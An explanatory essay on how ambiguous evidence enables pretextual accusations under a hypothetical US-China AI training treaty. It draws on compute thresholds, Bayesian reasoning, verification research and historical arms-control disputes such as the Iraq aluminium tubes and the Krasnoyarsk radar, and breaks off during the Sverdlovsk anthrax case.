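# Ambiguous evidence and pretextual accusations under AI treaties

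## What would an AI treaty restrict, and what is a pretextual accusation?

Most proposals for an AI treaty describe an agreement between states to limit, or at least disclose, the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. The usual target is training, the stage at which a developer builds a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. No treaty limiting training is in force. If one were, each government would have to judge from outside whether the others were complying, and most of what it could see (chip purchases, new data centres, rising electricity use) also comes from ordinary commercial computing. A government that wanted to accuse a rival could therefore usually find some evidence to cite. A pretextual accusation is an accusation of cheating, whether true or false, that a state makes mainly for some purpose other than enforcing the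 treaty, such as justifying a trade restriction or leaving the treaty.

### Chips, training and compute

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the model performs better. A program runs examples through the model, measures the error and changes the weights slightly, then repeats the process many times. Inference is running a model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a question or a piece of code, without changing the weights. Both happen on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Operators install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which provide power, cooling and fast connections between chips. Most chips that run AI can also train it, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that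 building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. So when a state says its chips do only inference, it may be telling the truth, but other states need some way to check.

"Compute" means the processing capacity of AI chips, or the amount of calculation done with it. A FLOP, the unit of calculation, is one arithmetic operation on a number. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, which is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that speed the run achieves, times the duration. Analysts often convert mixed stocks of chips into "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia H100, which can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. If a run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 H100s need about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 10,000 need about 290 days. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could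 also do it in 29 days, if the connections between the sites were good enough. Installations that look very different from the air can therefore carry out training runs of the same size.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a treaty requires a declaration or forbids the run. Domestic law offers precedents. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the American Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

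A treaty might limit training compute, even though the worry is about what the finished system can do, partly because there is no better measure. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the report that MIRI's text condenses, suggest that an ideal agreement might restrict development according to a safety case, a structured argument that a given system is safe. They fall back on training compute because AI safety is too poorly understood to support that, and because the size of a run is "sometimes" a proxy for risk. There is also a practical reason. Mark Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a large run is fairly visible because it takes chips, power and coordination, and that it can produce evidence before the model is complete and in use.

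Training compute is only a loose proxy for a model's abilities, though. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of FLOP, and reasoning models can gain abilities without a new training run by spending more computing on each answer. A state could therefore comply fully with a compute treaty and still surprise its rival with a much stronger model, which the rival might well take as proof of a secret training run.

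### A reference treaty

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, builds the argument around a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that is specific enough to test accusations against. It forbids any training run above a set amount of computation on "covered" chips (the types the treaty lists) unless the state declares the run in advance and lets it be monitored. Daley gives no figure for the threshold.

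Each country's law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat, governed jointly by the two states, would receive narrowly specified reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. Some of that other monitoring would presumably come from national technical means, the arms-control term for a state's monitoring of another from outside its territory, by satellite or signals intelligence. If the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat could request managed access, which is an inspection under rules that let the host shield anything irrelevant to compliance. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences would be.

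This is a weaker bargain than a cap on AI, because both sides may go on training models as large as they like. In return for giving notice, each gets warning from the other. Daley acknowledges that the deal makes sense only while neither side expects a large lead to bring a lasting and decisive advantage, since a state that expected this would have little reason to give its rival notice. Two parties are also too few, because other countries host chips and cloud services that either side could use.

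To prove a breach of this treaty, an accuser must show that chips of a covered type were used for training, that the run passed the threshold, and that the state either failed to declare it or kept the monitors out. A data centre of any size may run inference all year, train small models, or train a very large model that its government has declared. A photograph of a large building with many cooling units therefore does little to establish a breach.

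Scher and Thiergart work from three policy goals instead of a single treaty. The first is to locate AI compute, chiefly by tracking chips and their supply chain, which they think is more reliable than hoping to spot secret data centres. The second is to verify that known compute is not carrying out a large training run. The third is to verify that an evaluation is authentic, meaning that the model tested is the one its owner claims. The reference treaty needs versions of the first two but not the third, because it does not limit what a model can do. The larger difference is in the second goal. Scher and Thiergart want confidence that no run above the threshold is happening, so any such run is a violation. Under Daley's terms the same run is lawful once declared, so an accusation is essentially one of concealment. The accused can then also defend itself by showing that it declared the run,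 though it may be at fault for filing a late or sloppy declaration of a run it was entitled to carry out.

Most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart surveyed in 2024 still needed years of research before they could be used. They thought physical inspection could often replace the missing technology, given enough political will.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have a dialogue about AI and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but no agreement on training. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session had taken place by 24 September, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). President Xi was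 then in Washington for a state visit. The official Chinese list of the visit's results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a bilateral channel for AI incidents and an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due in November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy observed in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement. The two governments' accounts also differ on what to call the technology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

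In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, also says that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Daley expects much the same attitude from any leading state. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

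The leaders met again in Shenzhen later in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's official account of the AI talks was one line long. Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That principle concerns weapons and command, and does not limit how anyone trains a model.

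Of these steps, the incident channel is the closest to treaty machinery, but it is still far from it. Bessent described it as a way for either side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. An accusation concerns another state's conduct, and nothing public suggests that the channel would handle one. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

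Pressure for something firmer comes partly from inside the industry. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed over the summer. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development, which is a much earlier step than a treaty that relies on those tools.

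### Four kinds of accusation

Suppose the reference treaty is in force and Chinese satellites detect a new American data centre running at full load for ten weeks. No declared training run accounts for it, and Beijing accuses Washington of a violation. What the chips were doing determines whether the accusation is true, but not whether it is pretextual, which depends on what Beijing mainly wants from making it.

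In the simplest case, an American laboratory did train a model there, well above the threshold, and told nobody. Chinese officials believe their readings and want the run declared and monitored. Their accusation is sincere and correct, and the treaty is meant to allow accusations of this kind.

Suppose the officials are the same, but the chips instead spent the ten weeks answering questions from chatbot users, which is inference and legal. Nobody has behaved badly in this case. Beijing has made a sincere mistake because of a false alarm, which is a sign of violation produced by permitted activity.

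In another version of the chatbot case, Beijing has already decided to cut exports of rare earths to the United States and cites the data centre because it needs a respectable reason. This accusation is pretextual and false. It need not be a lie, since Beijing may not know what the chips were doing and may not much want to find out.

A pretextual accusation can be true. In a hypothetical case, Washington has known for a year that a Chinese cloud company trained one model slightly above the threshold without declaring it, and has said nothing. Then an American laboratory pulls far ahead, and giving China warning starts to seem against Washington's interests, so Washington publishes its evidence as grounds for withdrawing. China did break the treaty, but the accusation is pretextual because Washington passed up a year of chances to enforce the treaty and is now using the breach to end it.

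An accusation is pretextual because of its purpose, whether or not the accuser believes it. The American officials in the last example are certain of their facts, and they are right, but their accusation is still pretextual. Proving bad faith therefore does not clear the accused. A state caught cheating will have every reason to try to prove it anyway, because talking about the accuser's motives is easier than opening a data centre to inspectors. It is also a mistake to believe a charge because the people making it are plainly worried. The Chinese officials with the chatbot reading were plainly worried, but that did not make their charge true.

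The two questions also call for different evidence. Chip counts, usage records and inspections help establish what happened. An outsider would judge motive by when the accuser spoke up, what it demanded, whether it overlooked the same conduct in a friend, and whether it took up an offer of inspection. Motive does affect how much weight the accuser's word deserves. If Washington would have made the charge whatever the chips were doing, a third country learns nothing about the chips from the charge itself. Genuine satellite images released with the charge are as good as they would be from anyone else, though a motivated accuser chooses which images to release.

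Motive is also much harder to establish than a violation. The word "mainly" matters in the definition because a government's motives can be mixed. An intelligence analyst may sincerely believe in a violation that a trade minister finds convenient, and the resulting accusation reflects both motives. A secretariat that compares records with chip inventories may be able to find out whether an undeclared run took place, but it has no comparable way to find out why a government complained. If it had to prove bad faith before rejecting a charge, it would reject very few.

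Each of the four cases also calls for a different response. Good proof that the chips were doing inference would end the dispute over the sincere mistake. It would embarrass an accuser who wanted an export ban, though it might not stop the ban. In the case of the Chinese cloud company, no such proof exists. China could still benefit there from Daley's requirement that the parties agree beforehand which breaches are significant and what consequences each one carries, so that one run slightly over the limit would lead to extra inspections but would not entitle anyone to abandon the treaty.

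## Why is it cheap to accuse when the evidence is ambiguous?

A government might be able to accuse another of breaking an AI treaty at little cost to itself, whether or not it is right. The argument has five premises:

1. The signs of a violation are common among innocent states.
2. The accuser needs only one of them.
3. The accused has to prove a negative, namely that no undeclared run took place anywhere on its territory.
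4. The proof may expose secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.
5. The accuser can gain even if nobody ever proves anything.

The claim about common signs is close to arithmetic, while the claim about gains depends heavily on who is accusing and what they want.

### How little a common sign proves

Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, an analyst puts the chance that a rival is violating the treaty at 2 per cent. A satellite then picks up a possible sign of a violation, such as a large new data centre running at full load. This sign appears in 90 per cent of violations and 30 per cent of innocent cases. (All the figures are illustrative.) Out of 1,000 cases, 20 are violations, and 18 of those show the sign. The other 980 are innocent, and 294 of those show it too. So only 18 of the 312 cases with the sign, or about 6 per cent, are violations.

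A rarer sign might also appear in 90 per cent of violations but in only 1 per cent of innocent cases. About 10 innocent cases would then show it, alongside the same 18 violations, and the chance of a violation would rise to about 65 per cent. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the sign is in a violation than in an innocent case, is 3 for the common sign and 90 for the rare one. An accuser can truthfully say that either sign appears in nearly every violation.

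An analyst's conclusion also depends on their starting belief. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, points out that two groups can read the same evidence correctly and still disagree about whether a rival has cheated. An analyst who initially put the chance of cheating at 30 per cent instead of 2 would raise it to 56 per cent after seeing the common sign.

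Better monitoring can make a positive reading less convincing. In one of O'Neill's worked examples, an improved detector catches 76 per cent of violations instead of 30, and gives false alarms in 10 per cent of innocent cases instead of 20. The other side knows this and cheats less, so the chance of a violation falls from 53 per cent to 12. As a result, a positive reading from the improved detector is right only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the old one. The monitoring state has good reason to ask whether its rival would have dared to cheat. O'Neill concludes that some ambiguity is normal even in a treaty that works well.

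The accuser can also choose which sign to publish. If monitors watch for five independent signs, each of which appears in 30 per cent of innocent cases, an innocent state has an 83 per cent chance of showing at least one. The accuser can publish that one and omit the other four. But missing signs are also evidence. In the example above, one common sign present and another absent would put the chance of a violation below 1 per cent, lower than before anyone looked. Real signs are not independent, since a big data centre needs chips, power and cooling together, so the true effect would be smaller. Outsiders can correct for selective publication only if they know what the accuser looked for and did not find.

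### Proving a negative in front of a rival

Good records from one data centre can clear that data centre, but the accuser may reply that the run happened somewhere else. A lack of evidence may not help either, if the accuser already thinks the accused is good at hiding things. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe how this happened to Iraq. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely from presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had hidden such programmes before, so the agencies were not surprised to find little direct evidence. Iraq had in fact suspended the programmes by 1996.

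Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. They see this as an example of a general trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring must reveal enough that a cheat would probably be caught, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions, so no agreement is possible. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. The most successful arms limits of that period covered large warships, which states could count through ordinary espionage.

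In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can always find an acceptable deal if inspections reveal only whether each state is complying, however strongly they are tempted to cheat. A monitor in the model can miss a violation, but an innocent state never looks guilty, so the model doesn't cover a compliant state that must either reveal secrets to clear itself or accept damage to its reputation.

How hard that choice is depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies two relevant properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The paper explains that when distinguishability is low, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. When integration is high, those inspections reach more places that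 hold unrelated secrets. Daley contrasts a missile silo, which is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, with a fermenter, which may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

Daley places AI chips somewhere in between. A big cluster is easy to see, but it may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari make a similar comparison with chemical weapons, noting that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An inspector checking the size of one training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

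Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union also told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker concludes that states could manage the secrecy problem for AI too, but only if inspectors can examine chips without exposing the data and software on them. Otherwise, an innocent state could clear itself only by giving its accuser much of the information a spy would seek.

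### What the accuser stands to gain

Whether a government makes an accusation depends on its interests as well as on the evidence. O'Neill assumes that the monitoring state most prefers that the other side keep the treaty and that nobody make an accusation. A false accusation hurts such a state because it damages a working agreement. A state that wants to get rid of the treaty doesn't have this reason to hold back.

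An accusation can give a state both an excuse for sanctions and a respectable way to leave the treaty. Leaving without a stated reason looks like bad faith, so a state can cite a violation to make its exit look like self-defence. An accusation can also help a government persuade its own legislature to pay for a faster AI programme. None of these uses requires proof if the audience finds the accusation plausible.

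The accuser may also gain intelligence by demanding an inspection. Coe and Vaynman note that inspection teams can include spies, who may recruit sources or gather information for a later attack. If the accused state refuses the inspection, it looks guilty, although a state with valuable secrets might refuse whether or not it had cheated.

### Three inspections or seven

The negotiations for a nuclear test ban show how governments can use real technical uncertainty for political ends. In 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva outlined a monitoring system for a complete ban. Corden recounts that further work showed underground tests were harder to monitor by seismometer than the experts had expected. By 1962 the United States was insisting on seismic stations on Soviet territory and on-site inspections of suspicious events. Earthquakes were the obvious source of false alarms.

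By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and Daley observes that neither came from seismology. For the Soviets, inspections also carried a risk of espionage. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise on five might not have produced a ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

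The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has made the fullest case that "adequate" verification is a political choice. Gallagher's 1990 dissertation on the test-ban talks, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, treats judging whether another state is cooperating as a political problem in its own right, in which participants use arguments about verification to promote outcomes they already prefer. Gallagher's later book, *The Politics of Verification* (2003), follows the talks into the Clinton years and finds that the assumptions behind American policy shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement. Seismologists can estimate how often a network would miss an explosion of a given size, but they cannot say how many missed explosions a country ought to tolerate.

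The argument over muffled explosions followed the same pattern. *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations* traces the theory to a RAND report of March 1959, which proposed that a state could hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. This effect, called decoupling, is real, but its practical importance depends on the rock, the difficulty of digging the cavity and the other traces a test would leave. Opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and say that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable, while supporters could stress how hard the method was to carry out.

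When the US Senate debated the comprehensive test ban treaty in 1999, opponents were making the same point they had made for 45 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) examines two earlier test treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union had observed since 1977 without ratifying them. The two governments spent 1982 to 1990 renegotiating how to verify them. The paper explains that some American opponents feared ratification would lead towards a complete ban, and that technical doubts gave them a respectable reason for delay. Under the Senate's two-thirds rule, just over a third of its members could block a treaty.

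In February 2026, the United States accused China of using decoupling to hide a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, said that day that the comprehensive test-ban treaty's monitoring network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Eleven days later, he added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, around the time of the alleged test. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that one signal had features consistent with an explosion but that earthquakes can produce the same pattern. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared satellite images from before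 and after the date and saw no significant change in the tunnel area they examined. They concluded that the images did not settle whether China had tested, since it could have done so elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace.

Even the geology is disputed. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies report in which decoupling reduced the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of up to 70 in salt, but only 20 to 40 in other rock. A 300-tonne test could therefore look like one of as little as about 4 tonnes in salt, or 8 to 15 tonnes in other rock. Liang says China's past tests at the site were in granite and other rock, but Rodgers and Bermudez describe the site as built into a salt lake and well suited to decoupling.

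China called the accusation a "fabrication of pretexts for its own resumption of nuclear tests". The timing gives this some support. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others, and the American official who made the accusation mentioned that announcement just beforehand. But Rodgers and Bermudez suggest a more innocent reason for the five-year delay, which is that American experiments between 2021 and 2023 may have helped analysts interpret the 2020 data. The United States has since continued that work by blowing up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn what a decoupled test looks like, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). Such experiments could eventually provide a sign with a higher likelihood ratio.

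### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse under an AI treaty. Fear of espionage leads a state to restrict monitoring, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. In the other country, the politicians and agencies whose consent is needed for the treaty cite that doubt and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage.

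AI itself could speed up the loop. Software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from harmless-looking data. An analyst might use a series of routine compliance reports to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially by combining them with power use, hiring and satellite images. The monitored state also has to worry about what future software will find in data it has already handed over. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach. Daley bases all of this on historical analogy.

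The loop combines two explanations that partly conflict. Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics causes trouble only because the trade-off between transparency and security is usually severe. If they are right, a way of proving compliance without revealing secrets would solve most of the problem. Gallagher's account suggests that determined opponents would still find some other doubt to raise. The renegotiation of the 1980s gives each view some support. New procedures changed attitudes about Soviet compliance, but only after eight years of talks in which opponents used technical arguments to delay.

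### What holds accusers back

A false accusation damages the accuser's credibility. The United States lost credibility this way after citing Iraq's aluminium tubes as evidence of a nuclear weapons programme. This is one reason states do not make accusations all the time, as they presumably would if accusing carried as little risk as the five premises suggest. To illustrate the loss, suppose a government would make an accusation in 80 per cent of violations and 60 per cent of innocent cases. A listener who thought a violation was 2 per cent likely should raise that estimate to less than 3 per cent on hearing the accusation. If the government still accused in 80 per cent of violations but in only 2 per cent of innocent cases, the same listener should raise the estimate to about 45 per cent.

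Other states seem to wait for more than an accuser's word. Eleven days after the United States made its charge against China public, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed it, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis from the Polish research institute PISM. Their silence is weak evidence of disbelief, since an ally may have no data of its own or may not want a quarrel with Beijing. Still, an accuser that needs allies to join its sanctions has to persuade them. One that only wants to leave a treaty may not need to persuade anyone outside its own government, so losing credibility abroad deters it much less.

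Publishing good evidence can also harm the state that holds it. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Carnegie and Carson on the dilemma of a state that has caught another cheating. Disclosing its proof may show others how to avoid detection, or make them less willing to comply. A vague accusation carries less of that risk, so the accusations that are safest for the accuser may often be the ones with the least evidence. Governments can also raise a suspicion privately. By September 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China about the suspected tests in quiet talks, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), which quotes the *Wall Street Journal*.

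States may also accuse too rarely. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties, write that states have tended not to request formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator was backed by a great power. A small country that suspected a Chinese or American client state of hiding a training run would have to weigh its evidence against the trade and protection it could lose. Ambiguous evidence makes it easier for such a country to justify staying silent, and easier for a strong state to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want unusual compute readings to trigger inspections automatically, without any state having to make an accusation.

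## What happened when earlier arms control accusations rested on ambiguous evidence?

We may never know whether China tested a nuclear weapon in 2020, but four older disputes over ambiguous evidence were resolved. The accused state's innocent explanation was true in two and false in two.

| Case | Sign | Accusation | Innocent explanation | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Orders for aluminium tubes | Centrifuges for nuclear weapons | Rocket casings (true) | Match with declared rockets, design records, interviews | 2 years to the inspectors' finding, 3½ to the post-war one |
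| Kara Sea | Tremor near a Russian test site | Secret nuclear test | Earthquake (true) | Location at sea, shape of the seismic waves | Days for seismologists, 11 weeks for the CIA |
| Krasnoyarsk | Huge radar far inland | Missile-warning radar in a forbidden place | Space tracking (false) | Position, direction and design, then a Soviet admission | About 6 years |
| Sverdlovsk | Anthrax deaths near a military laboratory | Leak from a weapons plant | Tainted meat (false) | Russian admission, then a map of the victims | 13 years to the admission, 15 to the map |

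### Tubes for rockets or centrifuges

In March 2001, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium alloy tubes. Such tubes could serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. Iraq said it wanted them for rockets, but the CIA thought they were for centrifuges. In October 2002, most American intelligence agencies called the purchases "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 inquiry that President Bush ordered, explains how the agencies got this wrong.

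Every agency agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and many analysts treated this as evidence that Iraq meant to use them that way. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, disagreed because it thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to make good centrifuges. Iraq also wanted enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, when 10,000 to 14,000 would have supported one bomb a year. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department that the tubes were probably for rockets. The Energy Department still believed, for other reasons, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

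The best evidence about the tubes had been on file since 1996, when Iraq declared to inspectors an 81-millimetre rocket with a casing of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions. The Energy Department published those dimensions within the government in August 2001, but the army's rocket analysts, who advised that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies, later said they had not known the dimensions. In September 2002 an officer suggested that the CIA obtain the specifications of the Italian rocket Iraq had copied. The CIA turned this down as unnecessary because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

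Because Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, the CIA and the army's analysts dismissed the explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. They then treated evidence for that explanation as a sign of deception, so almost nothing could count against their theory.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, which the agency's head presented to the UN Security Council on 7 March 2003, concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. The inspectors had compared design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples with what Iraqi staff told them in interviews. They also noted that Iraq had broken UN sanctions by trying to buy the tubes, which was a much smaller violation than the one Washington alleged. The invasion began less than two weeks after the presentation.

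American analysts had also wondered why a crude rocket needed such precisely made tubes. The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear* (2004), by the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, traced the precision to a committee that tried in 2000 to make the rockets more accurate. The committee cut the permitted variation in a tube's weight from 150 grams to 30. A production engineer then set one tolerance twice as tight as the rocket required, to be sure the tubes would pass military inspection. An analyst who assumed that Iraqi engineers ordered only the precision they needed would have misread these specifications. Some questions remained, since by the end of 2002 Iraq was making rockets from cruder home-made tubes, but the Iraq Survey Group found nothing that tied the high-precision tubes to centrifuges.

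The analysts seem to have been sincerely mistaken. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements. Senior officials, though, were selective. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said in September 2002 that the tubes were "only really suited" to nuclear weapons programmes, a claim that The New York Times later contrasted with the experts' doubts. Rockefeller (2008), presenting the findings of the Senate committee he chaired in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, said that officials had left out the Energy and State Department dissents. The committee declined to judge why. Prados argues in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that the campaign to sell the war began before the intelligence was ready, which would make the tubes at least partly a pretext. But officials convinced that Iraq was dangerous might also have left out the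 doubts, and it is unclear from the record which motive came first.

### An earthquake near a test site

On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia had its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the comprehensive test-ban treaty the year before. Smith (1997), in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, reports that a monitoring centre in Virginia took about an hour to place the tremor at sea, more than 60 miles from the island. Two days later, a CIA-led committee discarded readings from Russian and Swedish stations because it thought their sensors were poorly calibrated. It concluded that the tremor had probably occurred at sea but might have come from the test site. The alert it sent to policymakers left out this uncertainty and, by mistake, gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test. The State Department summoned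 the Russian ambassador to complain.

The committee was also suspicious because satellites had photographed Russian technicians lowering equipment into holes at the test site, with cables running to nearby buildings. Russia said these were experiments without a nuclear explosion, which the treaty permits. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that such experiments use much of the same equipment as real tests. The two ambiguous signs were unrelated, but each made the other seem more suspicious. The United States carried out similar experiments in Nevada that summer and had refused to let international observers watch.

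Richards and Kim (1997) explain in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* why the tremor was an earthquake. Seismic compression waves travel faster than shear waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. At a station in northern Finland, the gap was about eight seconds longer than it had been for a Soviet nuclear test, which meant the tremor had not come from the test site. Its compression waves were also weak compared with its shear waves, as is typical of earthquakes. A smaller tremor followed about four hours later. Some of this evidence came from outside the treaty's network, because the network's nearest station happened to be out of action that day.

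Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the tremor had almost certainly been offshore. A week later Russia's atomic energy minister called it "an ordinary earthquake", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test* (1997). On 4 November the CIA (1997) accepted that the event was "almost certainly" not nuclear but would not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* called this evasion inexplicable. A little caution was justified, since Ringdal (1997), a Norwegian seismologist, had no doubt about the location but thought the data could not show how deep the tremor was.

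This looks like an honest mistake that officials were slow to admit. President Clinton wanted the Senate to approve the test ban and submitted it in September, so a Russian test would have been unwelcome news. But the suspicion was useful to some people, who cited the event as proof that nobody could verify the treaty. The *Washington Times* published the story 12 days after the tremor, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. Whoever gave the newspaper the story may have wanted a pretext, but the public record does not show it.

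### A radar in the wrong place

In the 1980s the Soviet Union gave a false explanation for a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. It exempted radars that track objects in space. From 1983 the United States complained that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar far inland, and the Soviet Union replied that it was for space tracking.

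A satellite could see where the radar stood and which way it faced, but the exception depended on the radar's purpose, which its design strongly suggested. Gertz, in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, describes a secret 1984 American report that concluded the radar could not track space launches and would fill the last gap in Soviet missile-warning coverage. In 1987 the Soviets let Americans tour the site. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* said afterwards that the radar was the wrong kind for tracking satellites, and that it was also underpowered and easy to blind. It could therefore break the treaty without adding much to Soviet defences.

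Soviet officials repeatedly offered to settle the dispute without admitting a violation. They proposed turning the site into an international space centre, or dismantling it if Washington promised not to leave the treaty for an agreed period, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. They also made a counter-accusation about an American radar in Greenland. By December 1986 the Soviets had acknowledged in an internal note that Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty because its antenna faced inland. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly admitted the violation almost three years later, in October 1989, calling the radar an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

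The American charge was correct, but it was also useful to the Reagan administration. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* recalls that the administration cited Soviet violations as a reason to press ahead with its own missile defences. However, the U.S. government (1988) said it had spent more than five years asking for the radar's removal, including through the treaty's own commission, and had told Moscow exactly how to correct the violation. A government that only wanted an excuse would have had less reason to do that. The United States stayed in the treaty until 2002. It is a matter of judgement how much the administration cared about the radar itself and how much about the argument it provided.

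### Anthrax downwind of a laboratory

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city. American agencies believed that spores had escaped from a military laboratory there, which suggested that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. This was fairly plausible, because anthrax mainly affects farm animals, and livestock south of the city had also died of it.

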